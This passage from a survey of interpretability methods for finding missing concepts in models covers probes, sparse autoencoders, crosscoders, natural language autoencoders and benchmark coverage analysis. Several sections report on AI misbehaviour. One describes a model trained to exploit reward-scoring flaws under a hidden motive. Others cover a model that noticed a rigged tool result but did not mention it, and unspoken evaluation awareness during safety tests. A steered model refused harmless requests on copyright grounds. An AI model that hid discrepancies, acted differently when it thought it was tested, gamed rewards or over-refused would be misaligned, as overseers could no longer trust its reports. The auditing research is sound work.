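Clustering builds the model's hierarchy, then compares it with a human one. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) start from the human hierarchy and measure how well it accounts for the model's uncertainty. They assume that a model is more likely to confuse things it represents as similar, so a model with human-like categories should confuse apples with other fruit more often than with motorcycles.

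The examiner first chooses a human abstraction graph, a set of concepts linked from specific to general, with no loops. For CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, the graph has 100 classes, 20 groups above them and a single concept at the top. The examiner then matches each of the model's outputs to a concept in the graph. For every picture, the model gives each class a probability, and the examiner calculates the value of each higher concept by adding the probabilities of the classes below it. The value of "flowers", for example, is the total probability of poppies, roses, tulips, orchids and sunflowers.

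The first measure, abstraction match, is the amount of uncertainty that disappears when one moves up a level. Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −Σ v log v, where v is the value of each concept at that level. It is zero when one concept has all the probability. The measure is the average over all pictures of

H(lower level) − H(higher level)

Boggust and colleagues illustrate it with three pictures where the model split its probability roughly 60/20/20. The table shows the entropies in bits, assuming the shark and the elephant each got the 60% share.

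| The model's three candidates | Entropy over classes | Entropy over groups | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three species of tree | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | 1.37 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Elephant, mushroom and a third unrelated class | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0 |

In the first case, the model identifies a tree, and only the species is uncertain. In the third, it confuses things that people would put in clearly separate categories. An accuracy score would not distinguish the two cases.

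The second measure, concept co-confusion, shows how often and how evenly a model splits probability between two concepts, which helps the examiner find unexpected pairs. The third, subgraph preference, compares two parts of the graph, such as specific and general answers, and counts how often the strongest concept in one has a higher value than the strongest in the other.

Boggust and colleagues tried the method on a small image classifier that labeled 67.7% of the test pictures correctly. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, moving up from these classes to the group "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty, so the model had apparently learned that group. Most of its mistakes were more serious than confusing members of the same group. The model settled on a single class or group for nearly half of all pictures, but these pictures accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. About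 half of its mistakes were on pictures where it spread its probability over at least four separate concepts.

They also interviewed seven specialists while they used the method. Three, who worked on testing language models, examined how older models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families completed sentences about people's occupations. One was surprised that a model often confused lawyers with painters. Another noticed that "professional" had received some probability in all 4,994 cases, and suspected that the training text often used the word for something other than an occupation.

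The other four were experts in medical coding who examined a dataset instead of a model. They compared the diagnosis and procedure codes on 3,372 sets of hospital notes with the full hierarchy of ICD-9, an older international classification of diseases. One noticed that codes for pregnancy and childbirth were rare, and two others worried that the data would not represent specialist clinics. The experts also found many "other" and "unspecified" codes, and worried that a model trained on them would not learn to distinguish the diseases they covered. This comes closest to the purpose of an audit, because the experts identified likely merged categories before anyone had trained a model. Nobody then trained a model to check whether it had these gaps.

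The interviews show that specialists could use the method to find things they considered important, but not that it works better than other methods, because the study didn't compare them. A serious limitation is that the method reveals little when a model is confident. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge this for correct predictions, but it is also true of wrong ones. If the hospital's network gives a notice of death a 99% probability of being about an appointment, there is almost no uncertainty to measure. Boggust and colleagues suggest extracting a model's categories from its internal representations instead, which requires different tools.

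### Questioning chatbots about their assumptions

A chatbot can answer open questions, so an examiner can also ask it to define a concept and see what it leaves out. Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, put 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard, all of which are now several generations old. Some questions were about the chatbots' own assumptions, and others tested them indirectly, such as "What is a human?" The researchers then looked at four aspects of the answers:

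- pluralism, or whether an answer allowed for more than one way of understanding the world;
- groundedness, or whether it described particular traditions instead of stereotypes;
- liveliness, or whether it treated such understandings as changing;
- enactment, or whether the chatbot applied in practice what it said in principle.

The chatbots acknowledged that there are many views of what a human is, but their definitions all started from a biological individual. Bard described people as interconnected beings only when the researchers told it to consider non-Western views. The chatbots also tended to list Western schools of thought separately but group non-Western ones under broad headings such as "Indigenous ontologies".

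The chatbots could produce at least some of these concepts on request, but their default answers left them out. Similarly, in a drawing exercise in the same paper, GPT-4o drew a tree without roots when asked for a tree, and drew one with roots after the prompt added that everything in the world is connected. A user who never thinks of the alternative would not see it, so an audit that only checks whether a model can produce a concept could miss the problem.

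The evidence is thin, however. Haghighi and colleagues asked each chatbot each question only once and say they did not intend an exhaustive or systematic audit, although Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025) calls the study a "systematic analysis". The chatbots' descriptions of themselves are particularly weak evidence. A deployed model's learned settings normally stay fixed until its developer updates them, yet Bard's output described its internal model of the world as adjusting when it encountered new data. A chatbot's definition of a human is better evidence of its defaults than its account of its own ontology.

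Haghighi and colleagues also analyzed the design of Generative Agents, a simulation in which a language model controls 25 characters. The program scores the importance of events during the characters' waking hours, so it leaves out dreams and visions. As with Uber's rules, a reader could find this omission without examining a neural network. Whether this omission is a gap depends on what the simulation is for.

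### When a difference from people is a defect

All these methods find places where a model and people disagree. Not all of these disagreements are faults in the model, because people also disagree with each other. In the odd-one-out test that Xu and colleagues used, the consistency of people's own choices limited the best possible score to about 67.7%. The model's score of 52.4% is therefore closer to human performance than it looks, and when the model disagrees with one person, another person would sometimes agree with the model.

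The human reference can also be a poor fit for the task. The shark, whale and dolphin in the table above look alike in small photographs, but the CIFAR-100 hierarchy puts sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals. A model that groups them by appearance may be using the only information it has. The hierarchy also puts exactly five classes in every group, so it splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups. Boggust and colleagues found that one of these groups did little to explain the model's uncertainty, which is a problem with the hierarchy rather than the model.

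Some differences from the human reference may be improvements. LLaMA-3.1-70B listed 26 real kinds of orchid, while the Italian speakers listed 5. But about 18% of its answers across all categories did not appear in a large collection of Italian text, and some of these were inventions, such as a "red California fir". An overlap score counts both the real additions and the inventions as disagreement.

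Models with more human-like categories also don't necessarily perform better. In the comparison of 13 vision-language models, those that classified pictures more accurately tended to have hierarchies that matched the human ontologies less well, with correlations between about −0.2 and −0.45. An examiner therefore can't use resemblance to a human hierarchy as a substitute for testing how well a model does its job. These correlations don't show that human-like hierarchies make models worse, since other differences between the models could explain them.

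A mismatch is a category gap only if the task requires the distinction, so it is better treated as a suggestion for a test. Confusing sharks with whales is probably harmless in software that sorts holiday photographs, but it could cause false alarms or missed warnings in software that warns ships about whales. Most of the mismatches in these studies were never checked against a task, so they are evidence of different categories but not of category gaps.

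### What the reference list leaves out

Comparing a model's categories with a human list cannot reveal a concept that both lack, and even large lists have omissions. Boggust and colleagues point out that WordNet includes Patagonia and Chile but omits many towns, including Coyhaique. Expert lists also have gaps. The many "other" and "unspecified" codes that the medical experts complained about were partly a weakness of ICD-9 itself, and the World Health Organization made the codes more specific in the next edition.

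A second list from people who do different work can help. The hospital's bereavement office would probably include notices of death in its list, but someone has to think to ask that office.

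## Reading categories from a model's internal activations

If the hospital's network files a notice of death under appointments with 99% confidence, its outputs don't show whether it detected the death at all, but its activations might. Someone with access to the activations, usually the developer, can look for differences in them between messages that report a death and messages that don't, even when both end up in the same queue. Researchers have four main tools for this: probes, which require the examiner to name the concept in advance, and sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and natural language autoencoders, which can find concepts that nobody named.

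### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property of the input from the model's activations. To make one, the hospital could collect several hundred messages that report a death and several hundred similar ones that don't, record the activations that each message produces at one layer of the network, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

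where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and g turns the result into a probability. The network itself doesn't change.

If the probe recognises new death notices, the activations contain information that distinguishes them. If it fails, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it, as Barez and colleagues note. If the death notices are all long and the comparison messages are short, the probe may succeed merely by detecting length.

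Probes are a useful check on other tools. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examined language models trained to conceal one of six words. One common technique, which translates activations directly into the model's output vocabulary, failed to rank the hidden word highly in some conditions. Linear probes identified the word with an average accuracy above 98% in every condition, compared with 16.7% for guessing. An auditor using only the vocabulary technique might have concluded that the concept was missing.

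The drawback of probes is that someone has to think of the concept first. For example, a probe for death notices is easy to build once a bereaved family has complained, but an auditor may not think to build one before deployment.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features at a time. Reading the activations one by one rarely helps, because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder's features are meant to be easier to interpret. In a common version, the encoder, the decoder and the loss that training minimises are

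z = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>(x − b<sub>pre</sub>) + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the list of activations, z gives the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features so that only a few are active for any one input. A larger λ leaves fewer active. Some versions drop this second penalty and keep only the K strongest features. Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction one feature adds to the reconstruction. Together the columns form the dictionary, which can have many more entries than x.

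The features come without names, so a person or a language model reads the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. For a dictionary trained on US congressional speeches, the descriptions included postal reform and criticism of Congress for doing too little.

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in some large evaluations. In one with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, a classifier trained on the autoencoders' features did no better than one trained directly on the activations. In another with 500 concepts, simple methods worked better than the features for detecting a concept and for making a model write about it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after such results.

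Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these evaluations tested the wrong use of the features, because the researchers chose the concept beforehand in each one. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so there is little reason to expect it to be better at detecting a known concept. The features have an advantage when the goal is to find the concept, such as which properties of a headline make people click on it, because a dictionary can produce a list of candidates, unlike a probe.

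If they are right, the hospital should use a probe to check whether its network distinguishes death notices, and a sparse autoencoder to find out what else it distinguishes. The autoencoder's dictionary of features might include one for messages that a relative wrote on the patient's behalf, which could reveal that the nurses' protocol has no such entry. The dictionary is less helpful for finding what the network lacks, because it lists only concepts that the autoencoder found in the model, and somebody has to notice that one is missing.

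### Crosscoders

Comparing two models can make an absence easier to notice. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both. The two models read the same text, and the crosscoder rebuilds both sets of activations from the same features. Each feature i has one direction in model A, d<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>, and another in model B, d<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup>. Researchers usually compare their lengths:

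R<sub>i</sub> = ‖d<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>‖ / (‖d<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>‖ + ‖d<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup>‖)

A value near 1 means the feature belongs to A, a value near 0 means it belongs to B, and a value near 0.5 means they share it.

A standard crosscoder tends to overlook differences between two models, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than a feature that helps with only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Of 131,072 features, 5% could contribute only to the first model, 5% only to the second, and 90% to both. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 belonged to only one model. This design found more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, though usually with more false alarms.

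They then compared two pairs of real models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair they used 100 million matched pairs of activations, from an equal mix of web text and chatbot conversations. The features reserved for a single model included:

- in Qwen, agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, with narrower features for pro-China narratives about Taiwan, Hong Kong and "debt trap" diplomacy;
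- in Llama, American exceptionalism;
- in GPT-OSS, a ChatGPT identity and refusals to reproduce copyrighted material;
- in DeepSeek, another feature for agreement with the party's positions.

To check that these features influenced behaviour, Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened or weakened them while the models wrote, a technique called steering. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote something close to propaganda when they strengthened the party feature, and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. When they strengthened the copyright feature, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. Across 30 prompts for each feature, the main Qwen and Llama features each strongly affected their own model and had almost no effect on the other.

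The study is good evidence that a crosscoder can find real differences between models, but most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, so the copyright feature is the only main finding they describe as a surprise. The results also varied between training runs. All five runs on the first pair of models found the party feature, four found American exceptionalism, and only two or three found the narrower features about China.

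A hospital that was replacing its network could use a crosscoder to look for distinctions that the old network made and the new one doesn't. A feature found only in the old network would be worth investigating, but Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that a feature can be exclusive to one model even when the concept isn't. For example, Llama may well contain information about the party's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. Like a comparison with a human list, this method can't reveal a concept that both sides lack.

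### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary sentences. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector (the list of activations at one point in a text) and writes a short description. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the two together to minimise

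L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original vector, z the description, AR(z) the reconstruction, and E the average over many vectors and descriptions. Before this, both copies practised on summaries written by another model, because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense. The finished reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began, and even before anything in the message pointed to it. This suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. In terms of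 category gaps, the model had misplaced the boundary between English speakers and others.

In another case, the researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool for running code, and rigged the tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer before calling the tool, and they contained references to incorrectness at the point where it gave the answer. A separate method that traces how features influence an output supported the first finding. The discrepancy seems to have been represented in the activations but left out of the reply, much like an idle category.

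The audit also looked for evaluation awareness, signs that a model is treating a situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never mentioned any suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations. Testing the model's answers alone would not have revealed this difference. But in a simulated blackmail scenario, the method found evaluation awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 positions from each long answer.

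Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the method helped to uncover a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the scoring of its answers, which led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then tried to identify the motive behind these habits. According to Anthropic, when the agent had no access to the data used to implant the motive, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% without one. The autoencoder didn't help it find significantly more of the odd habits.

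The descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading them for recurring themes instead of details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the descriptions' assertions. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that someone's real name was coming, but supplied several wrong ones. The paper checked assertions only against the source text, so some of the unsupported ones could still describe something in the activations.

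False statements can survive training because training rewards descriptions from which the original activations can be reconstructed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that identifying activations in this way is different from describing them correctly. A nickname, for example, can identify the right person while describing them wrongly. When Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, false statements and poor writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, so the trend may depend on the model or the measure.

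Despite the errors, the descriptions can reveal distinctions that a model fails to report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text itself. An auditor who relies on asking a model what it distinguishes can therefore wrongly conclude that it lacks a concept. This may matter less for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

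A concept's absence from the descriptions is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the information may not be in the activations, that it may be there but contribute too little to reconstruction, or that the verbaliser may not yet have learned to express it. They found signs of the second explanation. Descriptions became more useful for identifying a book's period early in training, then less useful, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

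### From a missing feature to a missing concept

Suppose the hospital trains a sparse autoencoder on its network and finds no feature for notices of death. The network may still have the concept. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and caution that an inactive feature does not mean the information is absent. The missing feature has at least four possible explanations, which require different tests.

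| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the concept | Train probes on the original activations at several layers, using closely matched messages | Every probe fails, and the activations differ no more than they do between two wordings of one message |
| The dictionary missed the concept | Compare a probe on the original activations with one on the dictionary's features | Only the probe on the original activations succeeds |
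| The concept is split over several features | Search for a small group of features that together pick out the death notices | The group succeeds and no single feature does |
| The feature has the wrong description | Find the features that respond to death notices, then test their descriptions on new messages | One feature picks out the notices, but its description names something else |

Auditors should run the probe on the original activations first. If it succeeds, the network has some information about deaths, and the problem is in the dictionary or in how people have interpreted it. If it fails, the concept is more likely to be missing, but this isn't proof, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

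A dictionary can split a concept in several ways. It might have separate features for the death of a parent, the death of a spouse and funeral arrangements, and none for death in general. It might also have a general feature that fails to activate in some cases because a more specialised feature activates instead, which researchers call absorption. If the "funeral" feature also encodes that someone has died, the "death" feature may not activate on messages about funerals, and an examiner who tests it on those messages would wrongly report that the concept is missing.

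Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when one feature is enough. They treat a concept C as a set of points in activation space and call the remaining points D. For autoencoders with a ReLU encoder, some possible feature can separate C from D exactly when

Conv(C) ∩ cl(Conv(D)) = ∅

Conv means the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the set, and cl adds the region's boundary. Put simply, a flat boundary must be able to divide the two sets. A group of features that all have to be active together needs only

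Conv(C) ∩ cl(D) = ∅

so it can isolate a cluster that other points surround on every side. It can't isolate the surrounding points without including the cluster in the middle. For such a concept, an unsuccessful search through groups of this kind proves nothing about the model.

Zhang and colleagues also explain how a search can give different results depending on where it starts. In their example, one feature responds to all tigers and all cars. An examiner who starts with tigers will find this feature and two others, but one who starts with the feature may see mostly cars among the examples that activate it most strongly and label it "car".

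A feature's description deserves particular suspicion because it is usually based only on the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing the description on new cases, including similar ones that it shouldn't cover. For a feature described as representing death, the new cases might include a patient asking about a terminal diagnosis and a user who writes that a phone battery has died. Automatic interpretability scores are no substitute for this testing. The survey cites experiments in which these scores were similar for trained models and for models with randomised settings.

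### Why a readable concept may go unused

Finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that the model acts on it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered concepts with high accuracy even though the concepts were irrelevant to the model's task. At the hospital, a probe might detect politeness very well even if politeness doesn't affect where a message goes.

The information can also be relevant and still have no effect on the model's answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials in which a language model gave the wrong one of several competing answers. In one condition, a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected by chance. An examiner who found the right answer in the activations therefore could not have assumed that the model would give it. The result doesn't prove that the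 model was close to answering correctly, because the probe was trained on labelled answers.

An examiner can test whether a model uses a category by changing the activations that encode it and checking whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to sort features by how much a probe relied on them and how sensitive the model's true-or-false answers were to them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the answers flipped the model's answer substantially more often than removing the same number of random features or features that mattered only to the probe. Some of what a probe detects may therefore have little effect on the model's decision.

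Such edits need care. If z is the list of feature strengths and D the dictionary, an examiner who replaces the activations h with a reconstruction from the edited strengths z′ also loses everything that the autoencoder failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a version that keeps the lost part:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Even then, an edit can change the answer through a route that the unedited model never uses. And if a model has two routes to the same answer, blocking one may change nothing, so a concept that the model uses will look unused.

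Tools that read activations have so far been poor at predicting a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several of them, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's response. Even if the hospital's network marks urgent messages correctly, the queue software may ignore the mark. No test of the network would expose that problem, so the examiner has to trace the message all the way to the nurse.

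### Rare concepts, unstable dictionaries and curved concepts

A dictionary is most likely to miss rare concepts. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model represents each input as a sum of a few basic features. They prove that, with suitable settings, a dictionary then recovers the most common features first and adds rarer ones as its size increases. For the hospital, a feature for a concept that appears in one message in two thousand would be added only after features for many kinds of routine request.

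In earlier research, auditing agents could uncover the hidden motive with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including invented documents about flaws in scoring. They failed with one trained on data without those documents. In later tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder trained on general text found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. The natural language autoencoder, also trained on general text, found that idea only at a layer just before the middle of the model, and versions trained on a later layer missed it. Failing to find a concept with one dictionary from one layer is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

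Training the autoencoder on extra examples of rare cases can help, but the examiner must know which cases to add. Results can depend heavily on such prior knowledge. In an artificial test with 128 known features, Lamsiyah and colleagues reported that a method that adjusts how often features should be active recovered all of them when its assumed frequencies covered the true ones, but 3.9% when they didn't.

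Two dictionaries trained on the same model can also differ, so it is hard to know which omissions to take seriously. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* suggests that dictionaries have more in common than many researchers thought. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 entries. Between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. Some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew, apparently because they split into narrower ones, and then returned at larger sizes, so an examiner who tried only a medium-sized dictionary could miss them. Both models tested were built to produce embeddings, so these results may not carry over to chatbots.

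In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) doubt that every concept is a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for temperatures and colours also lie on curved shapes. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the model's predictions shifted smoothly.

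An autoencoder can represent a curved shape well with a small group of features that work together along its whole length. It can also cover the shape with many features that each respond to one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix the two, which makes the shape hard to recognise from individual features. At the hospital, urgency may well form such a shape, since it varies by degree. The dictionary might have one feature for mild symptoms, another for pain that began this morning and a third for emergencies, but none that looks like urgency as a whole.

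This also offers another explanation for unstable dictionaries, because a curve can be divided in many ways, and two training runs can divide it differently without either being wrong. If models are built from basic features, a larger dictionary should eventually contain the concept the examiner is looking for. But if the concept is a curve, a larger dictionary may only divide it into smaller pieces, and the examiner should search for groups of related features instead. Bhalla and colleagues propose finding these groups by checking which features tend to be active together and which rarely are, but they concede that this is unreliable when features respond to a mixture of things.

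### Concept frustration

In most of these searches, a person still has to suspect which concept is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer the missing concept from contradictions among the concepts already on the list. In its example, someone who thinks the Earth is flat describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. Along the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a traveller who dives into the ocean can get closer to both at once. Depth is the missing concept that explains why the two distances no longer relate as expected.

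The method needs three trained models that all use the same activations. One is an ordinary classifier for the task. Another is a sparse autoencoder, whose unnamed features have directions d<sub>j</sub>. The third is a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates the listed concepts and then predicts the answer from those estimates alone, and which gives each listed concept a direction q<sub>r</sub>. Let Z<sub>rl</sub> be the similarity between listed concepts r and l, and S<sub>rj</sub> the similarity between listed concept r and unnamed feature j. The three are frustrated, a term borrowed from the physics of magnets, if

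sign(Z<sub>rl</sub>) ≠ sign(S<sub>rj</sub>S<sub>lj</sub>)

In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so Z is negative. Depth opposes both, so each S is negative and their product is positive, which conflicts with the sign of Z.

The ordinary angle between two directions does not reveal these conflicts well, because many differences between activations have nothing to do with the task. Parisini and colleagues instead measure similarity with a matrix that gives more weight to directions that affect the classifier's answer:

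F̄ = average of p(1 − p)gg<sup>T</sup>

Here p is the probability the classifier gives to one of two answers, and g is the direction in which a small change to the activations would alter that answer fastest. The average covers inputs on which the classifier is uncertain. Averaging is essential because the matrix for a single input registers movement in only one direction, so the signs can never conflict.

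Parisini and colleagues tested the measure in 50 simulations of a search for buried treasure on a round Earth and 50 on a flat one. The task-weighted score was significantly higher on the round Earth (p = 0.005), while a score based on ordinary angles did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.12). In 600 larger artificial datasets, hidden concepts that contradicted the listed ones also made concept bottleneck models less accurate, but they did not make the task harder for the ordinary classifier than hidden concepts that reinforced the listed ones.

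The evidence from real data is weaker. In one of two tests, models had to recognise sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using positive and negative sentiment. The withheld concept was the sentiment's intensity, which rises with both even though they are opposites. In the other test, models told gulls from terns in photographs by white upperparts and a gull-like shape, without a concept for solid wing patterns. In both tests, frustration fell when the researchers added the withheld concept to the list. Each result had a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and came from ten rounds of training on overlapping data.

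Parisini and colleagues also knew the missing concept in advance and chose it because it would create a conflict. In a real audit, the method would point to an unnamed feature, and someone would still have to work out what it meant. The method can only find concepts that the model's activations already contain and the list lacks, so it would miss a notice of death that the network never registers. Some missing concepts also cause no contradiction. On the simulated flat Earth, depth still affected whether the treasure was within range, but it was unrelated to the two distances and so conflicted with neither.

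## Measuring which concepts the tests and the outputs leave out

A dictionary of features can describe both a model and a set of test questions. An auditor can run the questions through the model, record which features activate, and list the ones that never do as subjects the test may have left out.

That list is different from a list of the model's weaknesses, although people call both "gaps". Suppose the hospital tests its network on 2,000 old messages. If 40 of them report a side effect and the network misfiles 30 of those, its accuracy drops by 1.5 percentage points. It handles side effects badly, and the hospital needs to fix it. If none of the messages reports a side effect, the network could score 98% and the hospital still wouldn't know how well it handles side effects, so the hospital needs more test messages.

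*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests with a scoring rule. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks, with predefined triggers, and two tested for risks nobody had foreseen. Only 72 specified which risks they left out.

### The Competency Gaps method

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use a sparse autoencoder to look for both untested concepts and weaknesses. They first measure how strongly each concept is present in each question. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a question i has n tokens, and a(c, j) is the activation of concept c on token j, the concept's score for that question is

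s(c, i) = (1/n) Σ<sub>j</sub> a(c, j)

Dividing by the number of tokens, n, stops long questions from dominating the results, but it also dilutes brief mentions. Suppose a ten-token sentence about chest pain activates a feature at strength 1 on every token. The feature scores 1 if the sentence is the whole question, but only 0.1 if the sentence is the end of a 100-token complaint about a bill.

The coverage of a concept is its summed activation divided by the average over all concepts in the dictionary K:

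coverage(c) = Σ<sub>i</sub> s(c, i) / [(1/|K|) Σ<sub>c′</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> s(c′, i)]

If the hospital's dictionary had only four concepts, the result might look like this:

| Concept | Summed activation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Refill request | 12 | 2.4 |
| Change of appointment | 6 | 1.2 |
| Side effect | 2 | 0.4 |
| Death of a patient | 0 | 0 |

The four sums average 5, so each coverage figure is the sum divided by 5. For a suite of several benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues average a concept's coverage over all of them, counting it as 0 on any benchmark where the concept doesn't activate. They call the concept missing if the result is below e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.0067. Of the remaining concepts, they label the lowest tenth underrepresented and the highest tenth overrepresented, so some concepts will count as underrepresented however balanced the tests are.

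A concept's coverage also depends on how much the test contains of other concepts. If the hospital added refill requests until their sum reached 24, the average would rise to 8 and the coverage of side effects would fall from 0.4 to 0.25, even though the number of side-effect reports stayed the same.

The second formula measures how well the model does on questions that involve the concept:

performance(c) = Σ<sub>i</sub> m(i) s(c, i) / Σ<sub>i</sub> s(c, i)

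Here m(i) is the model's score on question i, from 0 to 1. Suppose the sum of 2 for side effects comes from two messages. The network misfiled one with a strength of 1.5 and correctly filed one with a strength of 0.5. Performance is then 0.5/2, or 0.25. For deaths the formula gives 0/0, so the concept gets no performance score and can't appear on a list of weaknesses. A concept counts as a model gap if its performance, averaged over the benchmarks where it activates, is below the same threshold of 0.0067.

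Both formulas take the test's answer key for granted, so notices of death labelled "appointments" would have some coverage and perfect performance.

### Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to several small open models. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, on ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. The benchmarks covered a few concepts far more than average and most concepts well below average. One of the ten best-covered concepts was discussion of English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams.

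Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts. All ten missed the same 314 out of about 45,000, or a little under 1%. These included legal concepts, such as regulatory compliance, and concepts about the AI's own conduct, such as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". The benchmarks did cover maintaining professional boundaries when asked to role-play, but it was among the ten concepts with the lowest coverage.

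Concepts about the assistant may be missing partly because the method measured activations on the questions and not on the model's answers. A feature for something an assistant writes is unlikely to activate on a maths problem. But this can't be the whole explanation. Bohacek and colleagues included the answers in a separate analysis of Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and a feature for rejecting inappropriate requests still had some of the lowest coverage.

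Omissions from a test are fairly easy to verify, because someone can read the test. With another model, Qwen3-4B, the method flagged compilation and computer security as underrepresented in SWE-Bench, the set of programming problems. None of the twelve software projects those problems come from is a compiler or a security project. In MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, almost no question activated the features for Cuba and military conflict together. Bohacek and colleagues searched the test and found nothing about the Cuban Missile Crisis.

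### How far to trust the reported weaknesses

The evidence for the model gaps is weaker, though Llama's worst concepts did include several areas where people had already noticed that language models were weak, such as dates and durations, palindromes and addition. Features for politely rejecting requests also did badly, while features for eager helpfulness did well. Bohacek and colleagues connect this with chatbots' known tendency to flatter and agree. They consider one theme, appeals to intuition, to be new.

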